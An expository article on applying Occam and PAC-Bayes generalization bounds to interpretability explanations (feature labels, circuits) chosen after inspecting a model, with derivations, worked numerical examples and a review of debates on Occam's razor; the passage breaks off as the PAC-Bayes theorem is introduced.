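# Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds for explanations of AI models chosen after inspecting the model

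## What it means for an explanation to hold on new inputs

Interpretability research tries to describe, in terms a person can use, what a trained AI model computes. A researcher may claim that a small set of a neural network's connections (a "circuit") carries out some task, that one internal quantity (a "feature") tracks some topic, or that a short written rule reproduces the model's decisions. Usually the researcher first watches the model run on some inputs, then tries several candidate descriptions and keeps one that fits well. Part of the good fit may be luck, in which case the description will do worse on new inputs.

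Occam bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct") are theorems of statistical learning theory that quantify that luck. Both require a prior, which is a set of weights, summing to at most 1, assigned to all possible descriptions before anyone sees the evaluation data. The smaller a description's prior weight, the larger the allowance for chance. Mathematicians proved these theorems for predictors fit to data, such as image classifiers, but the proofs also work for predictors of another model's behaviour. Few papers use them that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, comes close in its definitions. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it, and it defines one average error over all questions and another over the questions actually asked. In *Faithful and Stable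 Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Yan, Oikarinen and Weng proved guarantees of this general type for labels of single neurons.

### A label for one feature

A feature of a language model is a number that the model computes for each passage of text it processes. The feature "fires" on a passage when the number exceeds a fixed threshold. If a researcher proposes the label "mentions of rivers" for a feature, that label is an *explanation*, written $e$.

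A three-word label needs a *decoder*, a fixed procedure that turns an explanation into a prediction about the model's behaviour on any input. Here the decoder is a second language model, the judge, which receives the label and a passage and predicts, yes or no, whether the feature fires. For a circuit, the decoder would be an ablation method, which disables everything outside the circuit and runs what remains. For a rule, it would be a program that applies the rule. A different judge may interpret the same label differently, so any score applies to the label and the judge together.

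The *disagreement* $\ell(e,x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the prediction for input $x$ is from what the model does. In the example it is 0 when the judge's answer is right and 1 when it is wrong. The researcher scores the label on an *evaluation sample*, $n$ inputs drawn independently from one distribution $D$. The average over the sample is the *empirical disagreement*, and the average over the whole distribution is the *true disagreement*:

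$$r(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(e,x_i), \qquad R(e)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[\ell(e,x)].$$

Most features fire rarely, so on ordinary text a label that always led to the answer "no" would usually be right. The researcher therefore balances the distribution by flipping a coin to decide whether each passage comes from those where the feature fires or those where it doesn't, so that a useless label is right only half the time.

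The researcher can get the right answers by running the model, without the expert needed to test a medical classifier. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* that this sometimes removes the problem. If the distribution is also known, say Gaussian noise around one input, the researcher can draw as many inputs as the available computing power allows and estimate $R(e)$ as closely as needed. The gap between $r$ and $R$ matters when $D$ is something like real patients or real users' text, and only a finite sample of it exists.

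### One explanation, fixed in advance

Suppose the researcher writes down "mentions of rivers" before drawing the sample. The $n$ disagreements are then independent draws with mean $R(e)$, and scoring the label is ordinary estimation of a mean, which is how the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes testing a fixed classifier on a test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, limits how flattering the sample can be:

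$$\Pr\big[R(e) > r(e)+s\big] \le \exp(-2ns^2).$$

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it as follows. For every $t>0$, the expected value of $\exp\big(tn(R(e)-r(e))\big)$ is at most $\exp(nt^2/8)$; this is where the proof uses independence and the range from 0 to 1. Markov's inequality (a positive quantity seldom exceeds its average many times over) turns that into a probability of at most $\exp(nt^2/8-nts)$. The choice $t=4s$ makes the expression as small as possible and leaves $\exp(-2ns^2)$. Calling this failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $s$ gives the form that people use: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

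$$R(e)\le r(e)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The square root is the *margin*. At 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$) it is 0.122 for 100 inputs, 0.039 for 1,000 and 0.012 for 10,000. A label that is wrong on 10 of 100 passages therefore has a true disagreement of at most about 0.22. The 95% refers to the procedure, which gives a false bound for at most one sample in twenty.

### The best of a thousand

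Suppose a script produces 1,000 labels that have nothing to do with the feature, so each has a true disagreement of 0.5. On 100 passages, the number of right answers for each label behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The probability that any one label gets 66 or more right is about 0.0009. But if the 1,000 scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 66 is about 59%, and the best label will typically look about 66% right.

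A researcher who reports only the best of the thousand labels, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to it, gets an empirical disagreement of 0.34 and a margin of 0.12. The researcher concludes that the true disagreement is at most 0.46, but it is 0.5. The bound is false for any label with 63 or more right answers. A label fixed in advance gets that many with probability 0.006, well below the 5% failure rate that the bound allows, but the best of the thousand does so 99.8% of the time.

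Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each of the 1,000 labels individually. But the researcher uses the same sample to choose the best-scoring label and to measure it. The winner therefore varies with the sample, and its 100 disagreements are no longer independent draws with mean $R$. The union bound fixes this by adding up the failure probabilities of all the candidates, which gives a bound that holds for all of them at once. In general, the prior sets each candidate's share of the total failure probability. With equal shares for the 1,000 labels, the margin grows to 0.22 and the bound on the winner becomes 0.56, which is valid but uninformative.

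In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses to human emotions because they had tested many locations without correcting for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with random weights. The paper reports correlations between the network's activations on 300 film-review sentences and the sentiment of those sentences. Some are significant at the 5% level, but the paper notes that they would probably not survive a correction. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as one contribution statisticians could still make.

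In practice, a researcher revises a label after seeing its score, for example from "rivers" to "rivers and canals", and scores again, so the list of labels isn't fixed in advance. Counting only the labels tried therefore understates the search. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) models the process as a tree. A score on $n$ inputs can take $n+1$ values, the analyst may choose a different next candidate for each value, and the correction has to include every candidate in the tree. With 100 passages, the tenth label could be any of $101^9$, about $10^{18}$, even though the researcher wrote only ten.

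*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives the worst-case error for $k$ functions tested on $n$ inputs. It is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ if the functions are fixed in advance, but can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$ if they are chosen one after another in light of earlier scores. Ignoring constants, for 100 functions and 10,000 inputs the error is 0.02 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. However, the same paper notes that image classifiers tuned for years against one test set of 50,000 images still did well on a newly collected one. Whether searches for explanations overfit as little is an open question. A prior over all possible explanations removes the need to guess, because it already includes any explanation the researcher might reach, by whatever route. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that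 an argument from description length gives valid guarantees even when each step of the analysis depends on earlier results.

### What must be independent of what

The only randomness in these theorems is the draw of the evaluation sample. The model, the decoder and the prior must be fixed without using that sample, but they may depend on one another in any way.

The researcher may read every weight of the model before choosing a prior. If the weights show that the feature receives strong input from the words "river" and "delta", the researcher can give geographical labels most of the prior probability. The researcher may also use other inputs to choose the prior, as long as they stay out of the evaluation sample. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a study of automatic methods for finding circuits, runs each method on 100 discovery prompts at a time and evaluates on separate prompts.

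An explanation derived from the weights alone, before anyone has seen an evaluation input, needs no correction. Like the label written down beforehand, it does not depend on the evaluation sample, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with its margin of 0.12 for 100 inputs. The explanation's length and the number of ideas the researcher discarded while studying the weights do not matter. But this holds only for one explanation, scored once. A correction is needed if the researcher derives twenty labels from the weights and uses the evaluation sample to choose among them, or sees a poor score and returns to the weights for another idea.

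The prior must not depend on the evaluation sample. In the example of the thousand useless labels, someone could score the labels first and then declare a prior with all its weight on the winner. That would reduce the correction to zero and give the false bound of 0.46 again. Skimming the evaluation passages to decide which topics deserve prior weight is a milder form of the same mistake. Tuning the judge on those passages also breaks the guarantee, because the judge, as the decoder, helps turn a label into predictions.

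The evaluation inputs must not have been in the model's own training data, which is the condition people most easily overlook. Otherwise the behaviour to be explained already depends on the sample. In an extreme case, a feature might fire on exactly the passages the model saw in training and be labelled "fires on everything". The label's empirical disagreement would be 0 on training passages, but it would be wrong on every new passage. No prior can correct this, even if the researcher wrote the label down years in advance, because the values $\ell(e,x_i)$ are not a fair sample of the model's behaviour on new text.

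Li and colleagues prove a bound on how well simple local approximations of a model carry over to new data. They note that the bound holds when the model was trained on separate data from the sample used to fit the explanations. If the model was trained on the same sample, the bound needs an extra term for the complexity of the whole class of models. For a large neural network, that term would probably make the bound useless. In their experiments, they therefore split data the model had not trained on into two halves, one for fitting explanations and one for testing them, and found a visible gap between the results on the two halves.

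In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) bounded the error of text prompts that turn CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, into an image classifier. Their bounds rely on the same condition, that CLIP's image encoder never trained on the images used to choose the prompts. They could not check this because CLIP's training data are not public. If the condition fails, the theorem still holds, but a bound calculated from those images may not be valid. Their result is about prompts, but the condition also applies to explanations, with the explained model in place of the encoder.

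Akinwande and colleagues cite an analysis by CLIP's developers that found that contamination had a fairly small effect, and one passage among the billions in a language model's training text may barely change a feature. Still, a researcher who samples from the public web can rarely rule contamination out. Text written after the model's training cutoff is safer, though it comes from a somewhat different distribution.

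### One distribution, and behaviour only

Everything above refers to $D$. A label with a true disagreement of 0.05 can still fail on every Portuguese passage if Portuguese makes up at most 5% of $D$. If the inputs come from a new distribution, the disagreement can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. Without some assumption about how the distributions are related, the sample from $D$ supports no conclusion about disagreement on the new one.

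In the running example, a true disagreement of 0.10 would be good on the balanced distribution but close to worthless on ordinary text. Suppose the judge, using the label, is wrong on 10% of the passages where the feature fires and on 10% of the others. The true disagreement is then 0.10 on both distributions. A useless label would have a disagreement of 0.50 on the balanced distribution. On ordinary text, where the feature might fire on one passage in 100, the label "never fires" would have a disagreement of only 0.01. Of every 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would flag 108, and the feature would fire on only 9 of those.

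A guarantee from sampling also covers only how well an explanation matches the model on average. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a stricter guarantee by using formal verification to certify that a circuit agrees with the model across a continuous region of inputs. This involves no sampling, so there is no sampling error to correct for. The paper demonstrates the method on vision models. The certificate applies only to the specified region, which may not contain the inputs of interest.

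The other limit is that a bound on disagreement covers predicted behaviour and does not establish that the stated mechanism is the real one. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Researchers label one of its neurons "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If the markings and the opacity nearly always occur together in the sampled X-rays, a label naming either one has a low true disagreement, and a larger sample from the same source only confirms that the disagreement is low.

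The random BERT illustrates the point without any coincidence in the data. Besides the correlations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict sentiment from the activations of this untrained network, beat chance on sentences held out from the probe's training. Taking this result as evidence that the network computes sentiment is a mistake, which the paper classes as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. The paper also argues that for the most common interpretability questions, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and that better estimates of uncertainty are not enough to choose between them.

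The "input" $x$ in the definitions can be a passage paired with an intervention, such as replacing one activation with its value on another passage. The explanation must then predict what the model does after the intervention. Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged if the researcher draws these pairs independently. Some wrong mechanisms that pass on ordinary inputs will fail this test, but the guarantee is still only about predictions. In experiments with circuits, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that scores for reproducing the model's behaviour can rank the worse circuit above the better one.

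## The Occam bound: derivation, numbers and the choice of code

Equal shares of the failure probability were enough for a list of a thousand labels, but a researcher who revises freely might reach so many explanations that equal shares would make the margin too wide to be useful. The Occam bound instead gives larger shares, and therefore smaller margins, to explanations that the researcher favoured beforehand or that take few symbols to write.

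### The derivation

Before drawing the evaluation sample, fix a total failure probability $\delta$ and a prior $P$. Explanation $e$ gets the share $\delta P(e)$. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any single explanation at any failure probability, so for each $e$ separately

$$\Pr\left[R(e) > r(e)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\delta P(e)}}{2n}}\;\right]\le \delta P(e).$$

The probability that at least one explanation exceeds its limit is no larger than the sum of these probabilities, and the weights of a prior sum to at most 1:

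$$\sum_e \delta P(e)=\delta\sum_e P(e)\le\delta.$$

It remains to rewrite the logarithm. It splits into $\ln(1/P(e))+\ln(1/\delta)$, and the first part is the description length $L(e)=\log_2(1/P(e))$ converted from bits to nats. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, for all explanations at once,

$$R(e)\le r(e)+\sqrt{\frac{L(e)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 equally weighted labels, each has a description length of just under 10 bits, and the formula gives the margin of 0.22 found earlier for 100 passages. The set of explanations may also be infinite. Shalev-Shwartz's lecture course *Introduction to Machine Learning* uses the set of all Python programs as an example. No single margin could cover every program, but each program has its own finite margin, which grows with its length. The course's bound has $2/\delta$ where a one-sided bound needs only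 $1/\delta$, which is equivalent to making each description exactly one bit longer.

The Occam bound is named after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of learning from examples. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) showed that a program learns in Valiant's sense if it can always find, in reasonable time, a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations. In the textbook version (Kearns and Vazirani, 1994, chapter *Occam's Razor*), the hypothesis may grow with the sample, but more slowly, so for a large sample it compresses $n$ yes-or-no answers into fewer than $n$ bits.

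Both results concern hypotheses that make no errors on the sample. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) states the bound for any number of errors and any prior, and credits it to the 1987 paper and later work by McAllester. Langford puts "prior" in quotation marks because the weights need not express anyone's beliefs.

The 1987 theorem assumes that the answers are free of noise and that some hypothesis of limited length reproduces all of them. A model run without randomness satisfies the first assumption, so explanations of a model are in this respect an easier case than the classifiers the theorem was meant for. The second assumption may not hold for a large network. The Occam bound needs neither assumption. If every short explanation is bad, the empirical disagreements are high and so are the bounds.

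### From description lengths to a prior

Nobody can write down a weight for every possible label by hand, so in practice the weights come from a code. A code assigns each explanation a string of zeros and ones, called its codeword. The code is *prefix-free* if no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can always tell where a codeword ends. A toy code for feature labels might use 0 for "rivers", 10 for "lakes" and 110 for "coasts". The codeword for any other label would be 111 followed by the label's text and an end marker.

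Kraft's inequality turns such a code into a prior. If $|e|$ is the length of the codeword for $e$, then

$$\sum_e 2^{-|e|}\le 1,$$

so the weights $P(e)=2^{-|e|}$ are a permissible prior and $L(e)$ is just the length of the codeword. Shalev-Shwartz proves the inequality by tossing a coin. Write 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the tosses spell a codeword. A codeword of length $|e|$ comes up with probability $2^{-|e|}$. Because no codeword begins another, each sequence of tosses stops at one codeword at most, and the probabilities of events that exclude one another cannot sum to more than 1. In the toy code, "rivers" gets a weight of 1/2, "lakes" 1/4 and "coasts" 1/8, and all other labels share the remaining 1/8.

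The prefix condition is easy to violate by accident. There are $2^L$ strings of length $L$, so if every string of up to 100 bits could serve as a codeword, the weights would sum to 1 for each length and to 100 overall. The proof would then bound the failure probability only by $100\delta$, which is 5 when $\delta=0.05$ and therefore uninformative. Encoding the string's length as well prevents this. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025), this adds about $2\log_2 C$ bits to a string of $C$ bits, which is about 13 bits for a 100-bit string and 20 for a 1,000-bit string.

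Conversely, any prior can be turned into a prefix-free code in which the codeword for each explanation $e$ is less than one bit longer than $\log_2(1/P(e))$. Choosing a prior and choosing a code are therefore the same decision. If several codewords stand for the same explanation, the researcher may use the shortest.

### Free search, fixed code

The bound covers every explanation in the code at once. On at least 95% of samples, no explanation exceeds its limit, so on those samples the bound holds however the researcher picks one. Langford stresses that it is "legal" to choose a classifier by its errors on the same examples used to compute the bound. The researcher may read the evaluation passages, run a script over a million labels, or let a language model propose new labels after seeing all the earlier scores.

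The formula does not include the number of attempts. In the earlier example of successive revisions, the tenth label could be any of about $10^{18}$, and giving them all equal shares would require 60 bits for each. A label with a 30-bit codeword counts for 30 bits in the bound whether the researcher reached it on the first attempt or the tenth.

A researcher can also encode the choices made in searching for an explanation instead of the explanation itself. Langford describes codes that record which option an algorithm took at each step ("second choice, third choice, first choice"). A search that picks one of four options at each of eight steps has a 16-bit record, however long the resulting explanation would be in plain text. The bound is valid only if the options at each step depend on the evaluation sample only through earlier choices. Langford reports that such bounds for decision trees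 on standard data sets were informative in every case he tried.

The code, like any prior, must not change after the researcher has seen the sample. Moving all the weight to the best of the thousand useless labels gave a false bound earlier, and a partial revision is hardly better. Suppose the researcher sees the sample, decides that the winning label is a very natural idea, and gives it the one-bit codeword 0. The margin for 100 passages falls from 0.22 to 0.14. The bound is now false whenever the winner gets 64 or more passages right, which happens for about 96% of samples.

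The researcher would have given the codeword of length one to whichever label won, so across all possible samples each of the 1,000 labels gets a weight of 1/2. These weights total 500, above the limit of 1 in Kraft's inequality, and the proof limits the failure probability only to $500\delta$. Kraft's inequality appears to hold because the revised code for any one sample contains only one codeword of length one. Subtler revisions have the same effect, such as adding an abbreviation to the code, dropping a class of labels that "nobody would have considered", or switching from counting characters to counting words because the winner has few long words.

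### What a bit costs

These are the margins at 95% confidence:

| Description length | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits (fixed in advance) | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 10 bits | 0.070 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 100 bits | 0.190 | 0.060 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.590 | 0.187 | 0.059 |

Ten bits can pick one item from a list of about a thousand, and 100 bits can encode 12 characters of text at eight bits each. With 1,000 inputs, the bound for a 1,000-bit explanation (about 125 characters) is vacuous on the balanced yes-or-no task, where a useless label is wrong half the time. Because of the square root, a hundred times as much data shrinks every margin only tenfold.

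Solving the formula for $n$ gives the number of inputs needed to keep the margin at a chosen value $s$:

$$n=\frac{L(e)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2s^2}.$$

Each additional bit therefore requires $\ln 2/(2s^2)$ more inputs, which is about 139 for a margin $s$ of 0.05 and 35 for a margin of 0.1. The confidence level adds a fixed number of inputs, about 600 for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, so a 100-bit explanation needs about 14,500 inputs in total for that margin. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only as many extra inputs as adding 5.6 bits of description.

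A longer explanation has a smaller bound only if it fits well enough to offset its additional bits. Suppose the label "rivers" takes 20 bits and has an empirical disagreement of 0.12, while "rivers, canals and harbours" takes 60 bits and has 0.10. With 1,000 passages, the bounds are 0.21 for the short label and 0.25 for the long one. With 100,000 passages, they are 0.129 and 0.115, so the long label has the smaller bound. Selecting the explanation with the smallest bound is what Shalev-Shwartz calls the minimum description length rule. With 1,000 passages, this rule selects the short label, but the long one may well be more accurate, because the rule compares guarantees rather than true disagreement.

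Patching individual errors almost never lowers the bound. Suppose a 100-bit label is wrong on 20 of 1,000 passages, and the researcher adds "except in the passage about the Danube" to remove one error. Singling out one passage from 1,000 takes 10 bits, and singling it out from all possible passages takes far more. Even with only 10 extra bits, the empirical disagreement falls by 0.001, but the margin rises from 0.190 to 0.199.

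In the extreme case, this patching produces a table of the model's answers on the whole sample. Kearns and Vazirani point out that such a table is always available and that nobody would expect it to predict anything. The bound is also weak for such a table. There are $2^{1000}$ possible patterns of yes-or-no answers to 1,000 passages, so a code that can express them all needs at least 1,000 bits for a typical one. Even the sharper formula in the next subsection then gives an upper bound of at least 0.50 on the true disagreement, although the table's empirical disagreement is 0.

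### When an explanation is rarely wrong

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whether an explanation is wrong on half the sample or on none of it. If an explanation disagrees with the model with probability $p$, its score on each input, 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, has variance $p(1-p)$, which is small when $p$ is near zero. The average scores of accurate explanations therefore vary much less from sample to sample than Hoeffding's square-root margin allows for.

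The gain is largest for an explanation with no disagreements in the sample, and the proof is short. If $R(e)$ is greater than some value $\varepsilon$, the explanation matches the model perfectly on any one input with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$. It does so on all $n$ independent inputs with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to the explanation's share $\delta P(e)$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a limit for that explanation, and adding up the shares works as before. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every explanation with $r(e)=0$ satisfies

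$$R(e)\le\frac{L(e)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound has no square root, so ten times as much data makes it ten times smaller. A 100-bit explanation that is never wrong on 10,000 inputs has a true disagreement of at most 0.007, where the square-root form gives 0.060. Each extra bit requires only 14 more inputs to keep the bound at 0.05, or 7 more to keep it at 0.1. Kearns and Vazirani use essentially this argument to prove their version of the theorem for consistent hypotheses.

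Most explanations are wrong somewhere, and for them Langford uses the binomial distribution directly. If the disagreements are all 0 or 1, the number of errors in the sample behaves like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability $R(e)$. Suppose the explanation makes $k$ errors. The upper limit on $R(e)$ is then the largest $p$ for which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of at least $\delta P(e)$. A computer finds this value in a moment. For 10,000 inputs, 100 bits and 95% confidence, the two forms compare as follows:

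| Empirical disagreement | Square-root margin | Binomial margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.039 |
| 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.059 |

For disagreements that take values between 0 and 1, such as the difference between two predicted probabilities, the binomial calculation does not apply. A slightly weaker form does:

$$r\ln\frac{r}{R}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-R}\;\le\;\frac{L(e)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

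for every explanation whose true disagreement $R$ is greater than its empirical disagreement $r$. The left side is the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities of heads, and the largest $R$ that satisfies the inequality is the bound. At an empirical disagreement of 0.02 in the table's setting, this gives a margin of 0.022 instead of 0.021, so the loss is small.

Langford gives the example of a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 examples. If the forecaster fixes the rule in advance and tests it on fresh data, the upper end of a 90% interval for its true error is 0.50 with the square-root formula and 0.47 with the binomial formula. If the forecaster assigns the rule a prior weight of 0.1 before seeing the data and then chooses it using the same 100 examples, the figures are 0.54 and 0.51. With an error rate this high and a description this short, the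 choice of formula makes about as much difference as the correction for choosing the rule on the same data.

Langford shows that, in general, a better proof could not reduce the amount that each bit of code length adds to the bound. For any prior, he constructs a learning problem in which the binomial form of the bound fails with probability at least $\delta-\delta^2$. For $\delta=0.05$ this is 0.0475, nearly the full 0.05 that the bound permits. The candidates' errors in his construction are independent, as in the example of the thousand useless labels.

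Real explanations overlap much more. The labels "mentions of rivers" and "talks about rivers" will lead the judge to nearly identical predictions, yet the union bound counts them as two separate chances of a lucky score. Langford notes that if all candidates make the same predictions, the right bound is the one for a single classifier fixed in advance. PAC-Bayes bounds remove part of this looseness.

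### Whether the bound favours simplicity

The theorem can look like a proof of Occam's razor because it gives shorter codewords smaller margins. Kearns and Vazirani call their version a "formal justification" of the principle, though in a restricted setting. If that were right, a researcher could cite the bound as a reason to believe that the simpler of two circuits is the real one.

Judea Pearl had rejected this reading in 1978, in work on which the 1987 paper built. In a passage quoted in Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Pearl writes that simplicity was only incidental to his analysis, and that an arbitrary set with an equal number of hypotheses would have led to identical results. The derivation above confirms this, since it uses the fact that the weights sum to at most 1 but nothing about what the explanations are like. Shorter codewords give tighter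 bounds only because there are few short strings, so few explanations can have them.

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, uses a deliberately contrived example to show that the bound can hold for complicated rules. Number all possible classification rules in some order, and keep only those whose number has the form $m^{m^m}$, where $m$ is a prime no larger than the sample size. For a sample of 1,000 there are 168 such primes, so each rule can be described in 7.4 bits. If one of them makes no errors on the sample, its true error is at most 0.008 at 95% confidence. Yet nearly all of these rules are extremely complicated. For $m=11$, the serial number alone has about 300 billion digits. Shalizi adds that a random set of rules of the same size would work equally well.

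In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this observation to argue that the theorem gives no reason to prefer simple hypotheses. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) summarises his argument and replies to it. An Occam algorithm in the sense of the 1987 paper searches only the $C$ simplest hypotheses, for some number $C$. Herrmann's "anti-Occam" algorithm searches only the $C$ most complex ones. The proof depends only on $C$, so both algorithms need the same sample size. Herrmann adds that what counts as simple depends on the language used to write the hypotheses down.

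Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the anti-Occam algorithm is not well defined, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long and there need not be a most complex one. They add that the set searched must contain the right answer or something close to it, a condition that Herrmann's comparison leaves out. An Occam algorithm can meet this condition without knowing anything about the answer, by raising the length limit until the set includes a good hypothesis. There is no such procedure for an arbitrary set of $C$ hypotheses.

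Searching all rules above some length does not help either. For rules about inputs of 20 bits, almost all of the $2^{2^{20}}$ possible rules are long, and specifying one takes about a million bits. Herrmann avoids this difficulty by assuming that any set of $C$ hypotheses contains one similar enough to the truth. Keinath-Esmail and Louis object that this assumption is itself substantial knowledge about the problem.

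In their reply, however, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann's main point, that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple hypotheses more likely to be true, and they describe the 1987 paper's remarks on the subject as "decorative prose". They defend the algorithms as a practical way to organise a search when little is known. Shalizi has since commented that the anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined to him, but that both they and the original Occam algorithms depend on the choice of representation.

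Herrmann also complained that the implication runs only from short hypotheses to successful learning. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, and Keinath-Esmail (2023) strengthened it in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. It applies to families of concepts in which adding a list of exceptions to a concept yields another concept in the family. If some algorithm can learn such a family, an Occam algorithm can too. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis do not read this as support for the razor, because it shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for these families, not that it does better than other algorithms.

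Much of the disagreement about whether the bound favors simple explanations of AI models is resolved once the set of candidates is specified. With a finite list of 1,000 labels, a code can give the shortest codewords to the wordiest labels, and the bound still holds. With an infinite language, a code cannot keep giving shorter codewords to wordier explanations. The weights sum to at most 1, so at most $2^k$ explanations can have a description length of $k$ bits or less, and all explanations beyond some written length must have description lengths above $k$ bits. This is the only preference for simplicity that the mathematics imposes, and it is very weak, because a researcher could give description lengths of 30 bits or less to as many as a billion explanations of any kind before it had any effect.

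Sterkenburg defends a qualified version of the razor, which applies to sets of hypotheses and not to individual ones. A smaller set has a better guarantee, which is a reason to build one's assumptions into a small set before looking at the data. But the guarantee only relates the chosen hypothesis to the best one in the set, and any reason to think the best one is good has to come from knowledge of the problem. It is therefore worthwhile for an interpretability researcher to commit early to a small family of circuits if there are grounds for expecting it to contain a good one. After the search, the small size of the winning circuit shows that its score is probably not due to luck, but it is not additional evidence that the circuit is the mechanism the model uses.

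### Validity and usefulness

Any code fixed before the sample is drawn gives valid bounds. Wilson likewise notes that a prior need not contain the true hypothesis or play any part in the search, and that a poor prior only loosens the bound. A code is good if it assigns short codewords to the explanations that turn out to be accurate, and whether it does depends on the model and on the researcher's foresight.

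Guessing wrong costs surprisingly little, as long as the researcher does not guess too confidently. Suppose that, after studying the model's weights, the researcher picks out ten favourites among the 1,000 labels and gives them half the prior weight, while the other 990 share the rest. The margins for 100 passages, at 95% confidence, are then:

| Weight on the ten favourites | Margin for a favourite | Margin for any other label |
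|---|---|---|
| 1% (all labels equal) | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.173 | 0.230 |
| 99% | 0.163 | 0.269 |

A researcher who puts 50% of the weight on the favourites gains 0.049 if a favourite wins and loses 0.008 if another label does. Raising the share to 99% adds only 0.010 to the gain and makes the loss almost six times as large. Because the margin depends on the logarithm of the weight, it is sensible to give a good part of the weight to the favourites and leave a fair amount for the other labels.

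One way to make the choice of code matter less is to measure an explanation's length by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A classical theorem guarantees that for any two general-purpose programming languages, these lengths differ by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Since the constant does not depend on the explanation or the sample, its effect on the margin disappears as the sample grows.

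The equivalence helps little at realistic sample sizes. Suppose two languages differ by a constant of only 100 bits, and an explanation takes 10 bits in one and 110 in the other. With 1,000 inputs, its margin is 0.07 in the first language and 0.20 in the second. For a margin of 0.05, the second language needs 13,900 more inputs than the first. A real translator would also be much longer than 100 bits. A program of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 8,000 bits, which adds 1.1 million inputs at the same margin. Sterkenburg doubts more generally that Kolmogorov complexity is an objective measure of simplicity, because any hypothesis that is simple in one language is complex in some other.

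Wilson nevertheless bases bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, replacing the length of the shortest program, which nobody can compute, with the size of a compressed file. He treats the network's architecture as given, so describing it adds no bits, and reports that such bounds are informative even for language models with billions of parameters. When the compressed model is a large file and the training set is larger still, a difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters. But an explanation of a single feature may take 50 bits and be scored on 1,000 passages, so the details of the code can determine whether its bound is informative.

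There may be reasons outside the theorem to expect short explanations to succeed. Keinath-Esmail and Louis cite work by Louis and others suggesting that deep neural networks have a built-in tendency towards functions with short descriptions. The networks learned simple yes-or-no functions well but did poorly on complex ones, which are the great majority. If large models share this tendency, their behaviour may often have a compact description in some language. But that language may not be English or a list of connections, and a function that takes few bits to describe as a program may take many as a feature label.

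A researcher who can't decide between eight codes can combine them by giving each one-eighth of the total weight, as long as all eight are fixed before the sample is drawn. The combined weights still sum to at most 1, and each explanation is at most three bits longer than it would be in the code that describes it most briefly. At a margin of 0.05, three extra bits require about 416 more inputs.

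## PAC-Bayes bounds, and when fresh data does better

A union bound counts near-identical explanations separately. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid part of this double counting by giving one guarantee for a whole group of similar explanations. They also cover explanations that contain real numbers, which cannot be written exactly as finite codewords. However, the guarantee applies to a random member of the group. A researcher who can set data aside often gets a smaller margin by testing the explanation on that data.

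### The theorem

After seeing the evaluation sample, the researcher chooses a *posterior* $Q$, a set of weights over explanations that sums to 1. Despite its name, $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule. It may put all its weight on one label or spread it over every label that scored well. The average disagreements of an explanation drawn at random from $Q$ are

$$r(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[r(e)],\qquad R(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R(e)].$$

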